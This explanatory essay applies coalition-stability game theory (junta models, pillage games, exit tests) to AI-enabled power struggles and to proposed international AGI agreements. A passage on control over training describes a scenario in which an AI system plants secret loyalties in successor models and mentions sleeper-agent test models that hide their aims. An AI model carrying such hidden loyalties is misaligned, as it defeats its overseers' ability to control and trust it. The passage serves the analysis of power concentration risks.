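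Members have the most reason to leave if a breakaway group could gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all others permanently. Serrano gives the example of a vote in which any two of three players win the whole prize. A pair's value is then 100 per cent of the total, which is above two thirds, so the core is empty. By leaving, the pair would also in effect expel the third member.

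### A joint project that rewards its members

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a sketch by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries build AGI together. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to chip-making: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders together would hold 15 per cent. The rest would go to later investors and to countries that respect the project's rules. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval.

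The draft treaty is an interim arrangement with no withdrawal clause. Its members would replace it within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a party may not withdraw from a treaty with no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. A government determined to leave would probably care more about what it would lose than about whether leaving was lawful.

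Members would receive votes, the right to buy the most advanced chips, and profits in proportion to their investment. A country that left would presumably count as a non-member "in good standing" if it trained no large models without permission and attacked nobody. It would still get some profits, access to the models the project released, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke those conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

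Forethought wants outsiders to benefit because excluded countries might otherwise steal the weights, cut corners on safety or attack the project. But these benefits also reduce what a member loses by leaving. In the example with a total of 12, no division could keep all three members in if outsiders got 5 each. The project would have to offer non-members enough to keep them peaceful while giving members clearly more.

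The sketch gives the United States a large share to keep it in the coalition. A member that could get half the total alone will not stay for a third, and Forethought argues that the most likely alternative is a project dominated by the United States. The other founders could make going alone less attractive by refusing to supply chip-making machines, or by building a rival "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker. Forethought concedes that many such threats are very unlikely today, but expects them to become more plausible if governments believe AGI is close.

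An American exit after AGI exists would be the hardest to prevent, and the sketch tries to limit what the United States could take with it. Half of the computing would be in other founding countries, and all the founders would have access to switches that disable the data centres. If it proves technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could read them unless two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, agreed. The United States could then leave with a working model only if five other founders joined it, so an analyst has to run the exit test on groups of six as well as on single countries.

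Ordinary penalties would do little to restrain the United States while it was still a member. The draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes for any enforcement decision, so the United States could block one with its 52 per cent.

### A halt that disarms those who leave

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement would have no end date, but a country could withdraw with twelve months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests.

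During those twelve months, a departing member would have to remove from its territory, or permanently disable, its advanced chip-making equipment and any chip cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Only members may own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A former member that seemed to be working towards superintelligence would also face what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes as a last resort. The incentives to join are security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions where those aren't enough.

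On paper, then, a country that leaves has less AI than one that stays, so it gains very little by leaving. This may be realistic for a small country. But the United States and China could refuse to give up their chips, and each would have to judge whether the other would really bomb a nuclear power's data centres. They would also be the first two members of the governing council, which acts only by consensus, so either could block a formal finding against itself. The draft does, however, let any member take protective action on credible evidence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger devices, such as switches that would let each power shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

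Whether a government would do better by leaving also depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Suppose it values a continued halt at 10, a superintelligence that it controls at 30, and a catastrophe at −100. Leaving aside penalties and rival projects, it gains by leaving if it puts the chance of catastrophe below about 15 per cent. If it values catastrophe at −200, the threshold is about 9 per cent. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt, but a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent would leave in the first case and stay in the second.

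MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the halt to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one in which China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. It acknowledges that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does. The comparison is weaker for superintelligence, because governments may disagree about whether it is a threat or a prize. MIRI thinks it plausible that either the United States or China will be fairly convinced of the danger while the other only has doubts.

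### How much notice a leaver should give

Finke proposes a five-year limit on the computing power used for training, and would let members withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He has in mind a country outside the agreement suddenly getting enough chips to catch up, and would include no withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who left at that notice could still stay ahead. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice to protect the remaining members, who would have time to see the leaver's chips removed.

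Past treaties give little reason to think that requiring a justification stops a state determined to leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under an "extraordinary events" clause, and North Korea used a similar one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many members don't recognise its withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required no reason for leaving, but one country's notice ended the treaty for everyone within two years. This made leaving less valuable, because a country that left couldn't count on its rivals keeping to their limits while it built more ships. But it also let any one country end the limits for all, and Japan eventually gave notice.

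## Checking whether a subgroup would expel the others

Members who expel a partner may keep all of a coalition's wealth, whereas those who leave take only part of it. In the example with a total of 12, a pair could earn at most 9 by leaving, but it would have the full 12 to divide if it could expel the third member and run everything without him. If any pair could get 12 this way, no coalition of three would pass the exit test.

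Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2007), in *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies*, start from much the same situation and find that three members can hold together, because plotters in their model can't make binding promises not to turn on each other later. The weaker plotter foresees that he would be the next target, so he refuses to plot. This is the simplest case of their theory, which covers coalitions of any size.

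### Powers, payoffs and the rule for winning

Each member *i* has a power *γᵢ*, a positive number, and the power of a group is the sum of its members' powers. A subgroup *Y* of a coalition *X* is winning if

*γ*(*Y*) > *α* × *γ*(*X*),

where the threshold *α* is at least one half and less than one. When *α* is one half, a subgroup needs only more power than everyone else in the coalition put together. When it is two thirds, the subgroup needs more than twice as much power as the people it wants to expel.

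The members who remain at the end divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power, so each gets *γᵢ*/*γ*(*X*) and anyone expelled gets nothing. Everyone therefore wants to be in the weakest coalition that will keep them. The theory also allows other payoffs that rise with a member's share of the coalition's power. Nobody can make a binding promise about later expulsions or the division of the prize.

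In the bargaining version of the model, a member proposes who should stay, and the others vote, with votes weighted by power. If a winning subgroup agrees, the people outside it lose their power for good and the survivors start again. The survivors divide the prize only when the expulsions stop. Far-sighted members need at most one round of expulsions, because they gain nothing from joining a coalition that will later expel them.

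The same answer follows from four conditions, or axioms, on the group that ends up ruling:

1. Some group rules, and all its members come from the original coalition.
2. The group has enough power to win against the rest.
3. The group is self-enforcing, so if it were the entire coalition, it would keep all its members.
4. If several groups meet the first three conditions, the one with the least power rules.

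The fourth condition follows from the payoffs. Two winning subgroups always overlap, since each has more than half the power. Members of both prefer the weaker one, where their share is larger. The weaker one's other members prefer it too, because they would get nothing if the stronger one ruled. Everyone in the weaker subgroup therefore wants it to rule, and together they have enough power to impose it. As long as no two groups have the same power, the four conditions determine a single coalition.

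To check whether a subgroup would expel the others, the analyst starts with single members and works up through pairs and groups of three to the whole coalition. A single member is always self-enforcing, because there is nobody to expel. For each larger group, the analyst looks for smaller groups inside it that are both winning and already known to be self-enforcing. If there are none, the larger group is self-enforcing too. Otherwise, the weakest of those smaller groups would take over.

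### Four coalitions under majority rule

In this example, *α* is one half and each member is named after its power. Three and Four can't last as a pair, because Four has 4 of the 7 units of power and can expel Three. No pair with unequal powers can last, for the same reason.

Adding Five brings the total to 12, so a winning subgroup needs more than 6. None of the three has that much alone. Every pair does, with 7, 8 or 9, but no pair is self-enforcing, so all three stay and receive 25, 33 and 42 per cent of the prize. Three would have 43 per cent in a pair with Four, but Four would then expel Three and take everything.

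If a member with power 10 joins them, the total is 22 and a winning subgroup needs more than 11.

| Subgroup of 3, 4, 5 and 10 | Power | Winning? | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member alone | At most 10 | No | Yes |
| Pairs without Ten | 7 to 9 | No | No |
| Pairs with Ten | 13 to 15 | Yes | No, Ten would expel the other |
| Three, Four and Five | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Ten with two others | 17 to 19 | Yes | No, the other two have at most 9 |

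Three, Four and Five form the only subgroup that qualifies, so they expel the strongest member. They can trust one another because their coalition is self-enforcing.

With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest members expel the weakest instead. The total power is 23, so a winning subgroup needs more than 11.5.

| Subgroup of 2, 4, 7 and 10 | Power | Winning? | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
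| Any member alone | At most 10 | No | Yes |
| Pairs without Ten | 6 to 11 | No | No |
| Pairs with Ten | 12 to 17 | Yes | No, Ten would expel the other |
| Two, Four and Seven | 13 | Yes | No, Seven has more than the other two |
| Two, Four and Ten | 16 | Yes | No, Ten has more than the other two |
| Two, Seven and Ten | 19 | Yes | No, Ten has more than the other two |
| Four, Seven and Ten | 21 | Yes | Yes, Ten has less than the other two |

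Two might like to join Four and Seven against Ten. But Seven would then have a strength of 7 against their combined 6 and could expel them both, so Four does better in a coalition with Seven and Ten, where the two strong members keep each other in check. To see who is in danger, the analyst has to work out which smaller groups would be stable, not just rank members by strength.

The five-member coalition with powers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 is self-enforcing. Its total power is 42, so Twenty is just short of a majority. The other four have 22 between them and could expel him, but Ten refuses to take part because Three, Four and Five would expel Ten next. Every other winning subgroup includes Twenty, who would have more than half its power. Even in the largest of these, with Four, Five and Ten, he has 20 of 39. Nobody wants to join him in expelling someone else, because he could then expel them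 without anyone's help.

The loss of any member upsets this balance. If Twenty dies, the three weakest members expel Ten. If any other member dies, even Three, Twenty has a majority by himself and expels the rest.

### Why removing or adding one member is dangerous

Acemoglu and colleagues write in their original paper that a coalition holds in this model because any subgroup strong enough to expel the other members would itself fail to hold. Game theorists call an agreement coalition-proof if no group can gain from a joint change that would survive further changes by smaller groups within it. Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston introduced this idea in 1987. It is less demanding than Aumann's strong equilibrium, which requires that no group can gain from a joint change, even if its members would soon betray one another.

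Such betrayals made no difference to the core, but they matter here because power is relative. While Five is in the coalition, Four has 4 units of power against the others' combined 8 and cannot expel anyone alone. He becomes a danger to Three only after the two of them have removed Five.

Under majority rule, and leaving ties aside, adding a single member to a self-enforcing coalition always makes it unstable. The old coalition is self-enforcing without the newcomer, and so is the newcomer alone. Whichever has more power is a winning subgroup, so it could expel the other and remain stable.

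The side that wins this comparison doesn't always end up ruling. Suppose Two, a newcomer with power 2, joins Three, Four and Five. The old members could expel him, but Two, Three and Four are also self-enforcing, and with 9 of the 14 units they can expel Five. Three and Four prefer this because it gives them a larger share. A strong member who proposes admitting a weak, apparently harmless partner may therefore be expelled himself.

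Removing a member from a self-enforcing coalition makes it unstable, just as adding one does. If the remaining members formed a self-enforcing coalition, adding the departed member back would make it unstable, so the original coalition could not have been self-enforcing. Among the three agencies, an accident, a merger of two or the collapse of one can therefore start an expulsion that nobody planned.

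The same reasoning shows which coalition sizes are stable when all members have nearly equal power. One member alone is stable. A pair is unstable because the slightly stronger member expels the other. Three is stable because a majority needs two members, and a pair is unstable. Four and five are unstable because three members can expel the rest and form a stable coalition. Six is also unstable because the three strongest members have slightly more than half the power. Seven is stable because a majority needs four, five or six members, and none of those sizes is stable. The next stable size is fifteen, and each later one is twice the previous size plus one.

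These numbers all change when members have exactly equal power. Egorov and Sonin describe a club of oligarchs who each have one vote and can exclude one another by majority. Two members are safe because neither can outvote the other, but three are not, because any two can exclude the third and then be safe from each other. The stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Three ministries that settle expulsions by force and have slightly different strengths could therefore be safer than three with equal votes on a board that can remove its members. Two partners can also last if neither could beat the other, although the theory rules out pairs in general.

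### A higher threshold can make expulsion easier

Raising *α* means that a subgroup needs more power to expel anyone. It also protects the subgroup's members from each other after an expulsion, which can be enough to make the expulsion worthwhile for them. With powers of 3, 4 and 5, the outcome changes several times as *α* rises. Four values of *α* are enough to show this.

| Threshold *α* | Superiority the attackers must exceed | What happens |
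|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 to 1 | All three stay |
| 57.5 per cent | About 1.35 to 1 | Three and Four expel Five |
| 66.7 per cent | 2 to 1 | Four and Five expel Three |
| 75 per cent | 3 to 1 | All three stay |

In the second row, Three and Four have 7 against 5, a superiority of 1.4 to 1, so they can expel Five. Four would then have a superiority of only 1.33 to 1 over Three, too little to expel him. Three knows this and joins the plot. The coalition becomes safe again only when the threshold is so high that no pair can expel anyone.

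If the threshold represents how hard it is to overcome a defender, then anything that favours defence raises it, such as well-guarded depots or robots scattered over many bases. The agencies might adopt such measures to reassure one another and inadvertently make an alliance of two safe enough to expel the third. Because a modest improvement in everyone's defences may be worse than none, they would have to rerun the whole procedure at the new threshold.

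### Stalin's inner circle

Acemoglu and colleagues apply the five-member case to the struggle over Stalin's succession. In Egorov and Sonin's version, Stalin has power 20, the security chief Lavrenty Beria has 10, and Nikita Khrushchev, Georgy Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin have 3, 4 and 5. The coalition holds while Stalin is alive. His death in March 1953 leaves 3, 4, 5 and 10, the combination in which the three weakest members expel the strongest. Beria's colleagues had him arrested that June, and he was dead by the end of the year.

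The story illustrates the theory but can't test it, because nobody measured these men's powers before the events. Many other numbers would fit equally well, as long as Stalin had just short of a majority and Beria had less than the other three together. The theory also implies that the coalition of 3, 4 and 5 should have held, but Khrushchev had pushed both Malenkov and Bulganin out of the leadership by the end of 1958. His power may have grown in the meantime, but almost any outcome will fit if the analyst can change the numbers afterwards.

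Some evidence supports the picture of a balance that included Stalin himself. Egorov and Sonin cite a history of his last decade in which no politician, not even Stalin, could act without first building a temporary coalition. They also cite studies of Africa, which found that ruling coalitions are relatively large and represent ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. This fits a model in which expulsion is risky and each group's share reflects its power, but it would also fit a leader who gives every large group some ministries because he fears that excluded groups will rebel.

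### Patience and the wish to be weak

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that juntas tend to shrink to one man, because members who plot either win and rule alone or fail and are removed. In *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) find that juntas do not tend to shrink this way when their members care enough about the future. In this version of the model, members receive their shares every period instead of once at the end, and each change of coalition leaves everybody slightly worse off. Three, Four and Five again stay together for good.

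Tullock is right that a junta ends with a single ruler if its members care almost only about the present. Three and Four expel Five, and then Four expels Three. The patience needed to prevent this depends on how long the plotters expect to rule together. Suppose members receive their shares yearly and Three expects one year with Four before Four turns on him. He would get 3/7 of the prize once by plotting, or 3/12 of it every year by refusing, so he refuses if his discount factor is above 5/12, or about 0.42.

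Most people are more patient than that, but a longer partnership is more tempting. With a discount factor of 0.9, Three still refuses if he expects eight years with Four, but joins if he expects nine. A plot can therefore succeed without a binding promise if the weaker plotter believes his own expulsion is far enough away.

Tullock also expected members to build up their power for the coming fight. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a member may do better by giving some of it up. If four members have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 7.5, the three weakest expel the strongest. If he raises his power to 11.5, they still expel him, because together they have 12. If he cuts it to 4.5, he can form a self-enforcing coalition with the members who have 3 and 4. The three of them expel the member with 5, and he receives about 39 per cent of the prize instead of nothing.

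Acemoglu and colleagues caution that this is not a general result, since more power can also help. In the example, they assume that the strongest member can add at most 4 units. If he could add 5, he would have 12.5 against 12 and could expel all the others, which is far better for him than 39 per cent. An agency that expects only modest gains from AI might therefore choose to stay weak enough for others to want it as a partner, while one that expects a very large gain has good reason to keep arming. Giving up power also helps only if the partners can see it. A ministry can scrap its robots in front of witnesses, but proving that no copy of a set of credentials remains is harder.

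The juntas paper also compares these coalitions with democratic ones. In a legislature, parties outside the government keep their votes. Three and Four can safely form a government without Five, because if Four later tried to drop Three, Five would vote against it to avoid the losses from another change. In a dictatorship, Five would have no vote to protect Three, so Three would not join. The ruling coalition is therefore often larger in a dictatorship than in a democracy, although Acemoglu and colleagues note that many dictatorships exclude most people from the contest from the start.

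### Where the assumptions strain when AI supplies the force

In the model, an expelled member's power disappears with him. In Egorov and Sonin's version, the survivors divide it in proportion to what they already have, which leaves their relative strengths unchanged. A real expulsion may follow neither pattern. If an expelled agency keeps some force and would side with whichever plotter the other attacked, it protects the weaker plotter, as Five's vote does in the legislature, and so makes the original expulsion more likely. If one plotter captures most of the expelled member's robots, the balance between the plotters changes, and a member who was too weak to risk the plot may now welcome it.

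Another assumption of the model is that a group's power is the sum of its members' powers. This is false for the agencies if the robots need both the defence ministry's depots and the intelligence service's credentials. Without the robots, the defence ministry has 40, the interior ministry 30 and the intelligence service 15. Any two can beat the third. Defence and intelligence, with the robots, have 115 against 30, defence and interior have 70 against 15, and interior and intelligence have 45 against 40. In each pair, the stronger agency could then expel the weaker one, since defence and intelligence can't use the robots against each other. If each agency wants as much as possible for itself, all three stay together, just as Three, Four and Five do.

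But the defence ministry would lose the robots if it expelled the intelligence service. If it needs the robots against rebels or a foreign enemy, the intelligence service can count on being kept. The two could then expel the interior ministry without fearing each other. Dividing control of a weapon between two members, which looks like a safeguard, can make a coalition of three unsafe by giving those two a lasting reason to stay together.

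Members must also know one another's powers. Three refuses to join Four in expelling Five because he knows that Four is stronger. If Three and Four each believe they are the stronger one, perhaps because each has a secret AI system, they will both agree to expel Five and learn which of them is stronger only afterward. An honest mistake can also make an unstable coalition look stable. Suppose an analyst estimates the members' powers at 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, but the strongest member's power is actually 23. The analyst will report a stable coalition when that member can already expel everyone else.

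Finally, each member's power stays fixed during the bargaining. Jandoc and Juarez (2017) study coalitions in which the winners' power grows with their share of the prize and the losers may compete again. A related dissertation, *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, finds that when power changes in this way, no rule can always select a coalition that is both self-enforcing and the one its members would choose. The dissertation obtains such a rule only by limiting how members' powers may differ or which coalitions may form. A member's power would change in this way if it could spend its gains on more computing power and use that to build more robots.

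### When AI lifts one member above the others

Suppose AI raises Five's power while Three and Four stay as they are. At 6.9, he is still weaker than the other two together. The coalition holds, and his share rises from 42 to just under 50 per cent. At 7.1, he is a winning subgroup by himself, so he expels them both and takes everything. Fear of a later betrayal no longer protects the others, because a single member is always self-enforcing.

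The other members would get little warning from how the coalition behaves, because it holds until it fails completely. They would have to watch the margin between the strongest member and the rest combined. For the agencies, this margin is small. The defence ministry has 40 against its partners' combined 45, and it would reach 46 if it could command just a tenth of the robots without the intelligence service's credentials.

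However, more AI doesn't necessarily favour the strongest member. Doubling everyone's power leaves the outcome unchanged, but adding the same amount to each member's power can keep together a coalition that would otherwise fail. With powers of 2, 4 and 7, the strongest member can expel the other two. If all three gain AI systems worth 3, their powers become 5, 7 and 10. The weaker two now have a combined power of 12, which exceeds the strongest member's 10, so all three stay.

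## Checking who can seize, hand over or switch off the AI systems

In that last example, the weaker two are safe only if their new AI systems keep obeying them. If the strongest member could switch off either partner's systems, even without capturing them, the partners' combined strength would fall from 12 to 9, and he could expel them both with his 10.

The analyst has to find out who else can command a coalition member's AI systems and who can stop them. A transfer of control is a change in who controls an AI system or its hardware, whether by consent or by seizure. A withdrawal of control disables a resource or ends another party's use of it.

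### Points of control

An AI force depends on at least six things, and a different party may control each of them.

| Point of control | Who can use it | How it changes hands | Who can disable it | Copyable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with a copy and enough chips | Copying, with or without permission | Each holder, but only its own copy | Yes |
| Training and updates | Whoever can alter the weights and install the result | Handover or theft of tools and access rights | Whoever can block installation | Mostly, along with the weights |
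| Credentials | Anyone who holds valid ones | Disclosure, theft or reissue | The issuing office, by revoking them | Yes, perhaps without a trace |
| Chips | The site's operator and anyone with remote access | Physical seizure or hacking | The operator or a saboteur | No |
| Electricity | Sites connected to the supply | Capture of power stations or lines | The supplier or anyone who cuts the line | No, though generators can stand in for a while |
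| Communications | The network's operator and authorised users | Capture or hacking of the network | The operator or anyone who can jam it | No, though members can build a second network |

Different actors often hold the power to use a system and the power to stop it. The interior ministry can't command the robots, but it can shut down the data centre. A foreign chip maker can't use or stop the system through chips it has already delivered, but it can refuse to replace them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. This would also let more governments stop part of the system.

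Theft is harder to notice when the thief makes a copy. A ministry would notice that ten robots were missing from its depot, but it could miss the copying of its credentials because it would still have the originals. Until it revokes them, both it and the thief can give orders, so the analyst has to know whose orders the robots would follow. Stolen weights are less useful to a thief without many chips. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of a very capable system, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. A thief with a small data centre could run far fewer copies.

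Control over training can matter long after the training ends. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction, including one to give the next generation of systems a secret loyalty. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, until one of them runs military robots. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", test models that hide their aims until they can act on them. These models show that hidden aims are possible, but not that they would survive several generations of training and testing. Forethought wants AI companies' security to hold even against their own senior executives, who might otherwise insert such loyalties or use a model without its guardrails.

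### Three partners and a captured fleet

The next calculations change the junta model's rule that an expelled member's power disappears. They use invented numbers for illustration and are not results from the published models.

Members A, B and C have powers of 5, 4 and 6. Members who together hold more than half of the total of 15 can expel someone. Under the original rule, all three stay, just as Three, Four and Five do, because if any two expelled the third, the stronger of them would then expel the weaker. A, B and C receive 33, 27 and 40 per cent of the prize.

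If captors can keep the machines they seize, A and B can expel C and divide its machines, with 2.5 units going to A and 3.5 to B, so that each ends up with 7.5. Neither can then beat the other, so each can count on half the prize. The trio fails because A and B both gain by expelling C.

B is safe only if A and B end up exactly even. If A captured 2.6 units and B 3.4, A would have 7.6 against 7.4 and could take everything. The machines must also all change hands at the same time. If they were transferred one by one after C's expulsion, A would start with 5 against 4 and could attack before B received any. Even if B got the first unit and drew level, the next unit would put one of them ahead.

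The quantity captured matters much less. If the fighting destroyed most of C's machines, a single surviving unit would still bring B level with A. Two captors can draw level whenever the captured power at least equals the difference in their own power. Every pair in a trio where nobody has a majority meets this condition, so A and C could also draw level by capturing B's machines, and B and C by capturing A's.

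A real fleet may be impossible to divide, because one set of credentials commands all of it. Whoever gets the credentials has an overwhelming lead, with A at 11 against B's 4, or B at 10 against A's 5. If both know that A will get them, B refuses to plot. If neither knows who will get them, each may see the plot as a gamble for the whole prize. On average, A gains from plotting if its chance of getting the fleet is above 33 per cent, and B gains if its own chance is above 27 per cent, so both gain if A's chance is between 33 and 73 per cent. Cautious members might still prefer a guaranteed quarter or third of the prize to a gamble that could leave them with nothing.

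Disabling machines can be more dangerous to the trio than capturing them. Suppose A alone can switch off C's entire force. A then has a power of 5 against B's 4, so it expels both partners and rules alone. A single number can't represent C's power here, because C's machines are worth 6 against B but 0 against A.

A must switch off nearly everything, though. If C keeps human guards with a strength of 2, the remaining powers are 5, 4 and 2. This trio is also stable, since B and C have 6 between them and can still resist A. A also has to win before C can get the machines running again.

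If the switch works only with B's consent, B refuses because it knows that A would expel it next, so the trio is stable again. This protection depends entirely on B's fear of A. It disappears if A and B could restart C's machines under their own command and split them evenly, because B could then trade its consent for half of the machines.

The veto could also prolong an emergency. If C's machines malfunctioned and began attacking civilians, B would still have reason to keep them running, because A could expel B as soon as they stopped. The partners might reassure B by having the switch also disable one of A's units, leaving 4 against 4. But A and B could then switch off C's machines and safely share the prize, so they would be tempted to do it when nothing was wrong. A temporary shutdown would be better if the machines restarted automatically before A could defeat B, since neither would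 gain much by misusing it.

A could also make the plot safe for B by scrapping one of its own units beforehand. The powers would then be 4, 4 and 6. A and B could expel C with 8 against 6, and neither could beat the other afterwards. A's share would rise from 33 to 50 per cent without A capturing anything. *Elite Persistence, Power Struggles, and Coalition Dynamics* (Fan, 2023) finds more generally that members who can give up power can commit themselves to a smaller ruling circle. Outsiders can also give up power in advance to deter a change of regime. Switching off an AI system isn't enough for such a commitment if its owner can switch it on again.

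### When members can take one another's power

Power that others can seize and keep behaves much like money. *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan 2003) studied a game in which wealth is the only source of power and any group with more than half of it can take everything. *Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006) extended the idea to pillage games, in which any group can rob a weaker one at no cost and is certain to succeed.

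*Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) uses a rule in which a new division of the wealth beats the current one if the members who would gain have more power under the current division than those who would lose. Members whose shares stay the same remain neutral. A stable set is a collection of divisions in which none beats another, and every division outside the collection loses to at least one inside it.

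With three members and wealth as the only source of power, the stable set contains three kinds of division.

| Shares | With a total of 15 |
|---|---|
| One member has everything | 15, 0, 0 |
| Two members have half each | 7.5, 7.5, 0 |
| One has half and the others a quarter each | 7.5, 3.75, 3.75 |

The powers of A, B and C aren't on the list. A and B have 9 against C's 6, so they can take C's share and hold 7.5 each, as they did when the captors kept the machines. Equal shares of 5 also fail because any two members can rob the third and split what they take evenly.

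The division into 7.5, 3.75 and 3.75 is the only kind that leaves all three with something. The two smaller members together hold as much as the largest, so neither side can rob the other. If one smaller member stayed neutral, the largest could rob the other, but would then have 11.25 and could rob the neutral one too. A smaller member who foresees this will help to resist. *Pillage and property* proves that every stable set can be represented as the core of a game whose members look ahead in this way.

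Even this balance is delicate. If the largest member loses a tenth of a unit to one of the others, they have 7.6 together to his 7.4 and can take everything he has. If he gains a tenth instead, he can take everything they have. Partners who could seize one another's robots would have to keep their forces in exact balance, which seems impossible when machines break down and new ones arrive every week.

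The stable shares depend on how wealth translates into power. If a member's power is the square root of its wealth, the three-way division becomes two thirds, one sixth and one sixth, and the largest member's power still equals the combined power of the other two. Another of Jordan's formulas multiplies a term for the number of members by a term for their wealth, and under that formula no stable set exists.

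Power that nobody can take away also matters. Suppose three members each have soldiers who will never change sides, and they compete for machines that provide 15 units of power. If each member's soldiers provide 20 units, a member who owns all the machines has 35 against his partners' 40, and they can take the machines from him. If each member's soldiers provide only 10, he has 25 against 20 and is secure. In this formula, a member who owns all the machines is safe only if they provide at least as much power as one member's soldiers. Replacing soldiers with machines could therefore let one member rule alone.

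These are mathematical results, and economists have had little opportunity to test them. Rowat and Kerber acknowledge that their assumption of equal built-in power limits the data that could be used to test them. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* drops the assumption to make testing easier. It finds that a game with three members whose built-in power differs has either one stable set or none.

The risk of being robbed can also prevent useful exchanges. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) considers assets that produce more in some hands than in others. Owners may block a transfer that would make everyone richer because it would also hand over power. Suppose C's machines would do more useful work in B's factories. Assume again that expelled members' power disappears. C could lend three units, leaving A, B and C with powers of 5, 7 and 3, and nobody would have a majority.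 Lending a fourth would give B 8 of the 15, enough to expel both partners. C could lend more than three only if it kept a reliable way to stop B from using the machines as weapons.

### When nobody knows who will win

So far the stronger side has always won, but in *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) the weaker side sometimes wins. An attacking group with power *a* defeats a defending group with power *d* with probability *aᵏ*/(*aᵏ* + *dᵏ*). When *k* is 1, a group with twice its opponent's power wins two times in three. When *k* is 3, it wins eight times in nine, and when *k* is very large the stronger side almost always wins, as in the junta model. The losers' power disappears, and the survivors may fight again.

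Applying this formula to A, B and C gives a different reason for war at each of three values of *k*.

| *k* | What breaks the peace | Expected share of the least willing attacker | Its share in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A and B attack C | B: 27.0 per cent | 26.7 per cent |
| 3 | A and C attack B | A: 35.0 per cent | 33.3 per cent |
| 4 | A attacks C, and B joins in | B: 24.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent |

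When *k* is 2, B expects A to turn on it after a victory but joins anyway, because it has a 39 per cent chance of winning that second fight. When *k* is 3, B's chance against A is too small, so B refuses. A will still join C against B, although C is the stronger of the two.

When *k* is 4, neither plot attracts both partners, but A can start a war by itself. B would have preferred peace, but if it stayed out, it would probably have to face C afterwards, and its expected share would drop to about 21 per cent. So B joins A, whose expected share rises to 59 per cent. One member's refusal to plot therefore doesn't protect the coalition if another can start the fight and force that member to choose a side.

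Polborn and Polborn find that every trio is unstable for most values of *k*. Stable trios exist only at some intermediate values, and only when all three members differ substantially in power. They compare the model with Rome's Second Triumvirate. Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three, in 36 BC while Mark Antony stayed out, and later defeated Antony as well.

The model probably makes war look too attractive, because fighting destroys nothing and the members can't buy peace. In the example where *k* is 2, B gains so little from war that it would refuse to fight if the war destroyed even 2 per cent of the prize. In practice, C could also offer B some computing time to stay loyal. The model doesn't include cyber attacks, but the outcome of an attempt to hack a rival's fleet may be hard to predict even for the more capable side, which would correspond to a low *k*. If so, doubts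 about who could seize the machines would weaken the fear of betrayal that keeps juntas together.

### When a supplier cuts off a customer

A member might not own the AI systems it uses. Many organisations pay to use models that run on the developer's computers, and the developer can end this access without touching anything the customer owns.

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told Elon Musk's SpaceX it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool. SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company two weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives 12 November as the proposed shutoff date, the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It would also withhold future models from Cursor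 in the meantime, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

In early October the proposed date was still five weeks away, so OpenAI had decided to withdraw but had not yet done so. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, had said that his team was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) reported that he also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". OpenAI's trust in Cursor changed when Cursor came under new ownership. If a coalition member seized a partner's rented AI systems, the supplier could similarly refuse to serve the new user.

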